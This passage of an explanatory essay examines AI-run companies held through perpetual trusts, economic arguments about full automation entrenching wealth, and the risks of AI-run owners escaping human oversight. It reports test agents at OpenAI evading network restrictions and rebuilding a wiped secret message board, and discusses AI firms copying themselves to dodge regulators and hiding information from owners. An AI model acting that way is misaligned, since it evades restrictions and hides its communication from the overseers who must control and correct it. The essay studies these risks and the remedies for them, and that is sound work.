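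Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have moved in the opposite direction, passing laws since 2022 that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws probably wouldn't stop any of the structures in the table, because the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even a law like that would have limited reach, because American states generally let the state where a company is registered set the rules for how it is run.

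### One chain from founder to factory

Suppose Tarn's founder has $78 million from the cash takeover and wants to build something that will outlast her. We leave out taxes and assume that Delaware has made the AIC permanent. She puts the money into a Delaware statutory trust for her descendants, with a local trust company as trustee. The trust becomes the only member of Tarn Holdings AIC. The AI manager buys 51 percent of ten small manufacturers worth $15 million each, for $76.5 million, and keeps the other $1.5 million in cash. This short pyramid controls companies worth $150 million.

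| Level | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A human | The terms of the trust, the first trustee, the original purpose of the AIC |
| Trust | The trust company's staff | Which AI manages the AIC, whether to add capital, whether to sue, whether to close it |
| Tarn Holdings AIC | The AI | What to buy and sell, how to vote, what to pay the trust |
| Ten manufacturers | Human directors and managers | Products, prices, hiring |

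Humans remain at the top and bottom of the structure. Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note, so the AI must choose people for the manufacturers' boards. With 51 percent of the votes, it can also replace them. Either the AI or the trustee can decide to pay money up to the trust, but the draft doesn't require either to do so. If the trustee never asks for money, Tarn Holdings can save all its income and buy more companies, much as Thellusson's trustees bought land.

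If the founder were the member herself, her death would automatically end her membership. Under the draft, an AIC without a member must pay its debts, hand over what is left and close. The same would happen if she went bankrupt or a court appointed a guardian for her.

When the trust is the member, none of these events affects the AIC. Like the monasteries that caused difficulty for medieval lords, the trust need never end, and the trust company can replace its staff. The founder's death does not end the AIC, though it removes the person who probably cared most about what the AI was doing. The planned trial admits only Delaware entities as members, so the rule about death would not apply there.

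A trustee who stops paying attention is a more likely problem. The AI must record everything it does, but the trustee doesn't have to read the records. The trustee owes the AIC a duty of care, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name. Since the trustee is the member, it would have to sue itself. Creditors, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask a court to close an AIC that is short of capital, breaks the law or goes beyond its purpose. They have no grounds if the AI obeys the law, pays its bills and sends the state its $1,000 tax each year. The founder's descendants could sue the trustee under ordinary trust law, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong.

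Tarn Holdings could therefore go from having an AI manager to having an AI controller without anyone signing a document. The trust company would keep the legal power to shut it down but would have stopped checking on it. No law on AI personhood would cover this change, which could also happen under today's law if a human trustee or director approved whatever an AI suggested.

AI companies regularly retire old models, and losing the AI would force someone to act. If an AIC has no manager, its member must appoint a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. If nobody does, a court may dissolve the AIC. But software that could move itself to a newer model might avoid this interruption. Requiring someone to confirm each year that they have read the records would be a more reliable check, but the draft doesn't do this.

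### When nobody can find the owner

Records of who owns an AI may also disappear. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for. If the record of its owner disappears, the newsletter keeps running and earning money, but the government doesn't know whom to tax. Some owners might arrange this on purpose. A tax-filing service with no known owner could avoid tax on its income and undercut competitors that pay. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised the related problem that an AI agent may create new agents that no human asked for, which might belong to nobody.

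Fagan thinks old property rules can deal with most of this. If investigators can trace an AI to its creator, or to a server that one person or firm uses, it belongs to that creator, person or firm, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If the AI runs on rented computers and investigators cannot trace it, it should go to whoever first gets past its encryption and takes custody. That gives someone a reason to look after it and pay its taxes. If capturing an AI would cost more than it is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

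The rule for untraceable AI suits an abandoned newsletter better than a company like Tarn Holdings. A prize of $78 million would attract skilled hackers, some of whom might destroy the ownership records first. It might also be hard to tell an abandoned AIC from one whose trustee wasn't paying attention.

A holding structure should be easier to trace, however, because companies keep lists of their shareholders. Each of the ten manufacturers' lists shows that Tarn Holdings owns 51 percent, even if nobody can find the people at the top of the chain. American states already take over shares and bank accounts when the owner has been out of touch for several years. But they mostly treat property as abandoned when its owner is silent, so an AI that answered every letter might prevent a takeover.

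## Would full automation make fortunes last longer?

An AI-run trust that lasts forever could still own a shrinking share of total wealth, because wages and new businesses keep creating wealth for other people. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a four-step argument that both sources would fade once machines could do all the work. Nearly all wealth would then go to whoever was richest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

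1. Capital has always needed workers. When owners accumulated more of it, each machine earned less and each worker earned more, so inequality from this source corrected itself.
2. Once machines can do every job, the correction stops, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.
3. Some owners save more or earn higher returns than others, and their share of wealth keeps growing.
4. The shocks that used to break up great fortunes become rarer.

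Trammell and Patel call an economy fully automated if machines could produce everything people value, or a close substitute for it, and there are plenty of machines. People might still work in such an economy, even for high wages. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will happen.

### Machines with and without operators

Suppose a town has ten sewing machines, each needing one operator, and only ten people who can work them. If rival owners bring in ten more machines, they have to compete for the same operators, and wages rise until the machines earn their owners almost nothing. If the machines could run themselves, the twentieth would make as many shirts as the first, and its owner wouldn't need to hire anyone.

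Economists call capital and labor gross complements when adding capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes when adding it raises that share. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. In the usual model,

capital income ÷ wages = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant. The table starts with an economy that produces $100 and pays $40 of it to owners. Capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same (figures are rounded).

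| | Output | To owners | To workers | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $40 | $60 | 40% |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | $143 | $20 | $122 | 14% |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | $196 | $112 | $84 | 57% |
| Perfect substitutes | $220 | $160 | $60 | 73% |

If capital and labor are complements, the owners have four times as much capital but half the income. If σ is 2, their income nearly triples, but wages also rise by 40 percent, so workers can fall behind owners without becoming poorer. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, each extra machine earns as much as the last, and wages stop rising.

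Thomas Piketty thought that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, had been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel agree with his critics about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be unlikely if accumulating capital always raised it.

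Scarce labor also reduced old fortunes' share of total wealth, because workers saved some of their wages. Suppose total wealth is five times yearly output, and workers save 5 percent of output. Their saving adds 1 percent to total wealth every year, and none of it belongs to an old fortune. After a century, the old owners would have only about 37 percent of their original share, even if they had lost no money. If wages disappeared, this dilution would stop.

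Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. But Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

### Who would start ahead?

Most people own little of the capital that automation would make more productive. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent.

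If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund and capital earned all income, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. Cheap houses don't help make robots, and the very rich are unlikely to want them, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### What would still wear a fortune down?

Newcomers have pushed most old families down the *Forbes* list. A founder can get rich without inherited capital because investors need the founder's ideas and work, and let the founder keep a large share of the firm in return. Trammell and Patel argue that this source of "wealth churn" ends when the entrepreneur is an AI system that somebody owns. New firms could still destroy old ones, perhaps faster than now, but both would belong to people who already had capital.

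This applies once automation is complete. So far, AI has been creating new fortunes quickly, as the young founders on the 2026 *Forbes* list show. Even after full automation, someone with little money might rent an AI entrepreneur and start a firm. Their success would depend on how much a good idea was worth without the capital to carry it out.

Bad investments would probably ruin fewer fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect everyone who spends the same amount on AI advice to get equally good advice, so investing talent would eventually stop mattering. Owners would still differ in how much risk they took, and those closest to the Kelly rule would grow richer relative to the rest. AI could also cut fund managers' fees, but a family's share of total wealth would not rise if every other owner's fees fell equally.

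Large owners might still get better returns because they can invest in private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Big investors can pay experts to examine a secretive startup, which small savers can't afford to do. If a few people owned nearly everything, firms would also have little reason to go public, since other savers would have hardly any money to invest.

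Trammell sounded less worried about this in an interview with Patel in June 2026. He expected AI to lower the cost of disclosure and said more people would probably find it easier to own a slice of the whole market. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. The trend toward private ownership is therefore weak evidence that small savers will be shut out for good.

Spending would matter more than it does now. If nearly all income comes from capital, and owners all earn the same return and pay the same taxes and fees, the earlier equation for a wealth share reduces to

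growth of share = average owner's spending rate − this owner's spending rate

An owner who spends 1 percent of their wealth a year when the average is 4 percent increases their share of total wealth by 3 percent a year, doubling it in 23 years. Under full automation, a family that wastes its money has no wages to start again with. The grandsons of American slaveholders recovered from their families' losses partly through marriage and connections, but connections are less useful when no job pays much. Trammell and Patel think a family might never recover from one spendthrift heir.

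Heirs would still split a fortune into smaller ones, unless the owner lived for centuries or the money stayed in one trust. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use such trusts after seeing how much money one bad heir can lose. They also think AI may make commitments easier to keep, because people may be able to bind an AI agent to a policy more firmly than they can bind a person.

### A trustee that never changes its mind

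In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors want different things. Written instructions only partly prevent this, because no founder can foresee every question. But a computer can copy an AI system exactly. An institution could keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. When a new question came up, it could start an untouched copy of the original system and ask what it would decide.

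Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution restores every copy each year to match the majority. A single copy would last about a century on average. With three copies, the original would be lost only if at least two were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, the chance of losing the original at any time in a million years would be about 1 in 2,300.

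This calculation assumes that failures happen separately, a weakness it shares with a diversified portfolio. If the designers misunderstood what the founder wanted, every copy would contain the mistake. A war or a cyberattack could reach all the copies at once. Rivals could also defeat an institution whose goals had not changed, so to last for millions of years it would need the power to defend itself, or protection from someone who had that power. Even then, it would eventually run out of usable energy.

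An AI trustee would only partly protect a family's fortune. It would not have run up expenses as Peter Thellusson's lawyers did, and it could follow his instructions for as long as its copies survived. But the trust would still depend on courts to enforce its ownership of the shares. The zaibatsu families, for example, knew what they wanted but lost their holdings when the Allied occupation of Japan forced them to give up their shares after the Second World War.

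Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, which does not make it likely. Holden Karnofsky used the idea to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but later listed it among his argument's weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later filled part of that gap.

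### Does labor have to become worthless?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. It would if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing without limit to get there, and people will keep adding to it only if the return covers depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, plus the extra return people demand for waiting to spend their money.

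Rapid progress makes machines easier to substitute for workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year. If investors also require 3 percent a year for waiting, capital would have to return 33 percent a year before depreciation for them to keep adding to it, however much already existed. If a shortage of land, energy or anything else pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 percent.

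The objection is partly about how fast machines could build copies of themselves. A set of factories that took three years to copy itself would return 33 percent a year, just above the threshold, while one that took four years would return 25 percent, which is below it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for an economy without workers. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to become a serious limit eventually, though they note that the owners of those resources receive only about 5 percent of world income today.

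But fortunes could last much longer even if Albrecht is right. In the earlier example, workers' saving reduced the old owners' share of wealth to 37 percent of its original size after a century. Suppose wages fell from 60 to 20 percent of output, while workers saved the same fraction of them and wealth was still five times output. The old owners would then have about 72 percent of their original share after a century. Whether the labor share reaches exactly zero matters for very long forecasts, but most of the effect comes well before it does.

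Alex Imas, who leads research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, gave Patel a different reason to expect wages to survive. People may pay extra for a human doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if software has done all the other work. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print when they thought a person had made it than when they thought AI had. The premium shrank when they learned there were 500 copies. If buyers soon had enough of whatever machines produced, they would spend more on work done by people.

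Trammell thinks new products would keep the rich from turning to human services once they have enough goods. A Mongolian herder centuries ago might have predicted that rich descendants, with all the horses and yogurt they could want, would spend the rest of their wealth on singers. But people invented other things to buy. Trammell also points out that owners who get bored with what machines can provide will spend their money, while owners who always want more machines will save it. The second group would end up with most of the wealth, so its tastes would determine how the money was used.

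Imas replied that rich people usually want admiration as well as wealth, and that industrialists have tended to build libraries. His reply and the argument he was answering could both be right, since a few rich people who kept saving would be enough for that argument to hold. In the past, such savers died and left their money to foundations or less careful heirs.

### Models of the road to full automation

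Other economists have asked whether an economy would ever get to the point that Trammell and Patel describe. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, model an economy that automates a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, so that it approaches full automation without quite reaching it. Human and automated tasks are complements, and

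growth of labor's share = (1 − σ) × wage growth − θ

If σ is 0.5 and 1 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, wages must grow by 2 percent a year to keep labor's share steady. If 5 percent are automated each year, wages must grow by 10 percent. Above some rate of automation, wages cannot grow fast enough, and all income eventually goes to capital. So fast automation can drive labor's share toward zero even when σ is below 1, which the usual objection to Piketty seems to rule out.

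In a draft from September 2024, Bond and Kremens estimated that US automation was below the threshold. AI has improved so much since then that the estimate is of little use for predicting the next decade. They also found that unequal investment returns make it more likely that capital takes everything. People who earn poor returns work more to make up for it, and the extra labor pushes wages down. Cheap index funds would therefore raise workers' returns and make that outcome less likely.

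In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation could undermine its own funding, because some of the investment in machines comes from workers' savings, which automation may shrink. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from machine income alone can pay for further automation.

Suppose an economy produces $100, with $60 going to workers who save 5 percent and $40 to owners who save 30 percent. If continued automation costs $14 a year, the owners save only $12 and need another $2 from workers. If automation then changes the split to $40 for workers and $58 for owners, total output falls to $98, but the owners save $17.40 and can pay the full cost themselves. These numbers are invented, but Edhan and Hellman prove that in their model automation can become self-financing while making the economy less productive.

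Breakaway would probably help old fortunes last. Before breakaway, AI companies need workers' savings, so pension funds and small investors can get a stake in return. Afterward, the existing owners could choose to keep all the new capital. However, Edhan and Hellman do not conclude that wages must disappear. There could be fewer jobs but higher average pay in those that remain.

### Would the owners still be human?

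In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but the premises describe an absurd world. The two assume that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions despite being far less intelligent than their machines, and live under a legal system that protects property of any size. If AI systems can own property, Mowshowitz argues, the ones told to seek the highest returns will end up with nearly all of it. If they can't, it will be hard for them to do business.

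Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey the property laws of 2025.

This does not refute Trammell and Patel, who were exploring what follows if their assumptions hold, but it weakens any prediction that today's rich families will own the distant future. Governments confiscated property from French, Japanese and Chinese owners in upheavals much smaller than full automation would be. An owner could also last without benefiting any people. In the June interview, Patel suggested that AI-run firms or other agents that always reinvested might grow until their preferences shaped the whole economy.

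Whether redistribution is possible also depends on whether humans keep control. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if human labor lost its value, partly because ordinary people might still be able to do a great deal of damage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit expects that ability to fade too, along with people's share of capital and their influence over the state. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit, but expects that if voters did keep control, they would redistribute on a huge scale. By then even a small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards.

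### Taxes and spending rules

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth, because an automated economy grows by reinvesting. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would distort saving less, but they think the largest owners would still end up with everything in the long run. Preventing that requires higher tax rates on larger fortunes.

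Albrecht warns that workers would pay for a capital tax as long as wages still matter. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax, and the government taxes capital income at 50 percent. Firms would then have to pay savers 8 percent before tax. Fewer machines would earn enough to cover that, so firms would buy fewer of them, and people who work with machines would earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad to avoid it, but they could still save less.

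Whether workers lose overall depends on how much of the tax revenue they receive. Bond and Kremens compared slowing automation with taxing capital to fund a basic income, and found that the tax helped workers more. Albrecht's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid high capital tax rates while most people live on wages, but a weaker one when most people no longer do.

Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Mowshowitz objects that if AI cures aging, the richest people may never leave an inheritance. Dynasty trusts already cause a similar problem.

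A minimum spending rule would work more directly. An owner who had to spend 4 percent of its wealth a year could not outgrow others who spent 4 percent by choice. Under the 5 percent rule for American foundations, a foundation's share of total wealth would shrink whenever the average owner spent less than 5 percent. This would hold however high the return on capital, although Trammell and Patel think the rule would become "close to meaningless" if capital returned many times 5 percent.

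Deciding what counts as spending would be harder. Trammell and Patel note that owners might try to count research as spending, though it can be a form of investment. Mowshowitz worries that a strict rule would make owners destroy resources just to comply.

Governments could also help small savers earn what big investors earn, by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by making it cheaper for firms to go public. These measures would not help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth. A government could buy shares and give them to these people, which Imas calls universal basic capital. Buying the whole market would be safer than buying only today's leading AI companies, because a rival might make those companies' shares worthless.

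In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) compared some of these policies in a computer model of an automating economy. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. An income tax that paid for a basic income hardly changed it. A wealth tax cut it to about 0.15, even though some owners hid money or moved it abroad.

The difference is large, but inequality is easier to reduce in this model than in Trammell and Patel's argument. Households die, and newcomers with little wealth replace them. A household's advantage in investing also halves in about eight years. Neither would apply to a trust that lasted forever and always had access to better investments.

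Wossnig's wealth tax also fails when the owners live abroad. In a version of the model based on Britain, a foreign company owns the AI and collects an eighth of the country's output in fees. Foreigners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the capital stock, which a tax on residents' wealth does not cover. Britain could instead tax the AI company's British revenue or the fees it sends abroad.

Full automation would make it easier to move capital away from such taxes, because a factory without workers can go almost anywhere. Owners don't have to move their machines, since they can let the old ones wear out and build the new ones elsewhere. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the owner puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the owner's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years with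 a 5 percent return, or about seven months with a 100 percent return.

Large countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments from America to banks that would not report their American customers. Trammell and Patel fear that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others combined, and no one could then threaten it.

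## Would lasting AI-run owners be more dangerous than lasting AI-run firms?

An automated owner would be hard to tax or regulate if it could build its next factory in any country, and an automated company would be hard to control if whole countries depended on it. Nobody has observed either for long, so the case for considering one more dangerous than the other rests mostly on argument. The evidence comes from human owners and firms, and from a few incidents involving AI agents.

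### Two organizations worth $100 billion

Suppose that Tarn Holdings, the AI-run company owned by the founder's trust, has grown from $78 million to $100 billion, which would take about 147 years at 5 percent a year. It now owns shares in a thousand firms. At the death rate used earlier, about 67 of them disappear each year, and Tarn replaces them.

Corbel Industries is also worth $100 billion. It has supplied pumps and control software to most of the world's water utilities for a century, and AI systems run the whole business. The AIs running the two organizations are equally capable and have the same aims, which differ somewhat from their human owners' aims.

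| | Corbel, the firm that never fails | Tarn, the owner whose firms come and go |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Customers and suppliers see what it does | A name on a thousand lists of shareholders |
| Ability to act | Can raise prices or stop a water supply today | Must work through votes, boards and share sales |
| Exposure to competition | A better pump could ruin it | A better pump costs it one small holding |
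| Ease of dissolution | A court can close it, but cities need its pumps | A court can pass its shares to someone else while every factory keeps running |
| Spread | One industry, many countries | Most industries, many countries |
| Correction by humans | Shareholders can replace the board, and regulators can inspect the plants | The trustee can replace the AI or close the company, if anyone is paying attention |

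Corbel could do more harm this week. Tarn would be harder to notice and harder for competitors to wear down.

### Competition tests business plans more than aims

Suppose Corbel sells $50 billion of pumps a year, and its AI spends $2.5 billion of the revenue on enlarging its own data centers for no commercial reason. A rival without this expense could charge 5 percent less. If customers can switch, Corbel has to stop the spending or shrink.

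Tarn could spend the same $2.5 billion a year forever. In the earlier arithmetic, an owner with no heirs earned 7 percent, paid 2 percent in taxes and fees, and needed to grow by 2.5 percent to keep its share of total wealth. That leaves 2.5 percent to spend as it likes, provided the trust asks for no money. Tarn sells nothing, so no competitor can undercut it.

The failure of its firms also wouldn't change what Tarn is trying to do. When 67 firms disappear, the AI that chose them buys 67 more for the same reasons. It might learn to avoid badly run pump makers, but it would have no reason to question its data centers.

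This argument assumes that Corbel has rivals. A firm may last a century because it is very good at making pumps, or because its customers have no other supplier. In the second case, it could spend money on its own aims as freely as Tarn could.

Tarn's AI could also direct many firms at once. If it held 51 percent of each of a thousand firms, it could choose all their boards. If copies of the same model also managed those firms, the firms might act alike without instructions. In a human conglomerate, managers disagree with head office, talk to journalists and leave for competitors, which limits what an owner can get them to do. Copies of one model would probably vary less than human managers do, though nobody has tested this in a large group of companies.

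### Groups that outlive their members

An incident at OpenAI gives some evidence about how AI agents behave in groups. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Agents in runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate communicated through their own message board. OpenAI wiped the board, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

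Those agents owned nothing, and OpenAI could stop the tests. Companies would be harder to stop because each has its own legal rights. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute discuss this danger in a December 2026 paper on what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes their argument. A group of AI-run companies could form new members and move assets between them faster than regulators could pursue any one of them, so dissolving a single company would achieve little.

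Hoel and Aguirre also think M-corps would have less reason than other companies to obey the law. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $10 million and carries a one in five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company that considers only money will break the rule. A human director would also have to consider the risk of prison. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving an M-corp's guilt. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in logs of AI reasoning. These might fill millions or billions of documents, perhaps in a form that people can't read.

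They propose several remedies.

- Every company would need a known person who truly controls it and answers for its conduct.
- A national register would link each AI agent to a human supervisor.
- The law would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm.
- International rules against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks.

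California already applies part of this approach. Since January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI system there cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result earlier in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites as a refusal to treat an AI system as a separate legal actor.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. A rich owner could exploit this gap cheaply. Paying a thousand people $100,000 each would cost Tarn $100 million a year, or 0.1 percent of its wealth. Even a thousand honest supervisors might miss the problem if each saw only one firm. The rule would work better against an owner if one person also had to answer for the whole group of firms.

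### Splitting and shared defects

An AI-run group could use limited liability far more often than a human-run one. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many companies with little money in each. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyzes this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

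Suppose Tarn owns a hundred delivery trucks worth $1 million each, and one of them causes $20 million of damage. The victims can collect the full $20 million if a single company owns the fleet, but only $1 million if each truck belongs to a separate company. With five trucks per company, they can collect $5 million, so Tarn still avoids paying three quarters of the damages. Zucca concludes that setting a minimum amount of capital for each company does little good, since companies with only a few units still shield their owner from most of the liability.

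*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, describes an extreme version in which a self-driving car is its own legal person. The manufacturer could then tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes the more hopeful view that legal status would give the courts something to punish. Punishment works only if the entity has something to lose, and although Tarn has $100 billion, the company that owns one of its trucks has almost nothing.

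Zucca's other concern is that many companies will run on the same model. Suppose a thousand companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail that year and the others can help pay for the damage. If the failures come from a defect in a model they all use, there is a 1 percent chance that all thousand fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the companies' pooled money would not cover the damage if they all failed at once.

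Insurance rules might not help much. Some require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 250 years would fall outside that limit, so the rule would give nobody a reason to prevent it.

Zucca argues that the model's developer should pay instead. When lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors, regulators make them keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Zucca thinks a developer would have to keep nearly all of the losses that companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm that the model's defects cause. Zucca would also combine the liabilities of all companies under common control, which would let the truck's victims reach Tarn's whole fortune.

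A shared defect would threaten Tarn too, because its thousand firms could fail together. An owner that installs the same AI in all its firms gains control but loses much of its diversification. This risk may be the best natural check on an AI-run owner, although it would limit the owner's power only through a disaster in which many firms failed at once.

### What an owner needs from everyone else

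If a government canceled Tarn's shares, Tarn's AI would have almost no resources left. The names in a thousand shareholder registers would change, but the factories would keep running. The zaibatsu families and Renault's heirs lost their holdings in much the same way, and most of the companies continued to operate.

Taking Corbel away from its AI would be much harder. A government could seize the shares and appoint a new board, but the board would still need someone who could run the plants. After a century without human engineers, perhaps only Corbel's AI would know how. The company also has its own machines, computers and stocks of parts, so it would keep running even if a court ruled that these belonged to someone else.

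The Dutch East India Company destroyed Jayakarta with its own ships and soldiers. Its investors could not have done this just by holding shares. This is only one case, but it shows why operating capacity matters in a conflict.

Broad ownership also weakens control. With $100 billion, Tarn could buy 51 percent of firms worth $196 billion in total, or 5 percent of firms worth $2 trillion. Tarn's money would be safer in the second case and spread across more of the economy, but Tarn would usually have to persuade other shareholders to vote with it. Index fund managers already have this problem, and they seldom try to tell a company what to make.

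The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that even large investors have little power over the people who run their companies. Managers know the business and think about it all day, while an investor with a thousand holdings has little time for any of them and can usually only prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AIs manage the companies.

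Millidge had human investors in mind. An AI-run owner could read every contract and email its firms showed it, so lack of time would matter much less. But if the firms' AI managers were equally capable, they could still decide what to show it.

Old owners may also lose ground to new firms. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and within 200 years they had become minor players. Millidge blames this partly on growth in new industries, where founders often needed little of the aristocrats' money. If 1 percent of wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the old owners' share after n rounds is

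0.99^n

which reaches one half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value in each round. At one half, they would have about 3 percent of the total after five rounds.

The same thing could happen to an AI-run owner if new AI-run firms paid for their own growth, because Tarn could not buy shares if nobody would sell them. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite, because in a fully automated economy somebody would already own the AI that founded each new firm. The two views differ on whether AI founders would have wealth of their own, and no one has evidence about that yet.

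Tarn would also be easier to pause than Corbel. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that legal rights for AI are compatible with a temporary off-switch, as opposed to a permanent kill-switch. A court could freeze Tarn's votes and trades for a month while it investigated, and hardly anyone would notice, whereas some cities might run out of water if it froze Corbel for that long.

### Would anyone use the right to intervene?

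People can still overrule Tarn. The trustee can close it at any time, and the founder's descendants can sue the trustee. Even if the law fully protects these rights, they have no effect unless someone exercises them. They would disappear if there were no human at the top of the chain of ownership, as President Milei's idea of optional human shareholders might allow.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to expect that people will stop using such rights, even if no AI plots against anyone. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens, and deliberate influence becomes harder because decisions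 are too fast and complicated to follow.

In the milder form of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people still own shares and receive dividends, and may be richer than ever, but AI systems make most of the decisions. Tarn's beneficiaries could be in this position without noticing any change in their bank accounts.

Competition drives much of the process. A company that insists on human approval moves more slowly than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. An owner should face much less of this pressure. Suppose careful human checks cost Tarn half a percentage point of return each year. It would take 139 years for Tarn's wealth to fall to half that of an identical owner without checks. Even if the checks cost 5 points a year, which seems a lot, it would take 14 years. Corbel could lose its customers much sooner. So if Tarn's trustee stops checking,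 the reason will probably be boredom or too much trust, rather than commercial necessity.

Ordinary shareholders provide some evidence of this. Most small investors don't vote, and most BlackRock clients who could choose how to vote haven't done so, although they can understand the decisions. Tarn's trustee would have the only vote, and so more reason to use it, but would also face much harder questions.

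Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding test for control. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and must have something to lose by failing to act. Tarn's trustee meets only some of these conditions.

- **Detect:** the records exist, but they may be too long to read.
- **Challenge and stop:** the trustee has the legal power to do both.
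- **Reverse:** it can buy back some shares, but it cannot undo the closure of a factory.
- **Something to lose:** it collects its fee whether or not it intervenes, unless a beneficiary sues.

The trustee might ask another AI to read the records. Fagan notes that company law encourages owners to delegate decisions to managers, and that owners could probably also delegate the broad monitoring of those decisions to machines. This could work if the second AI were reliable and independent, but if it ran on the same model as Tarn, it might miss the same problems.

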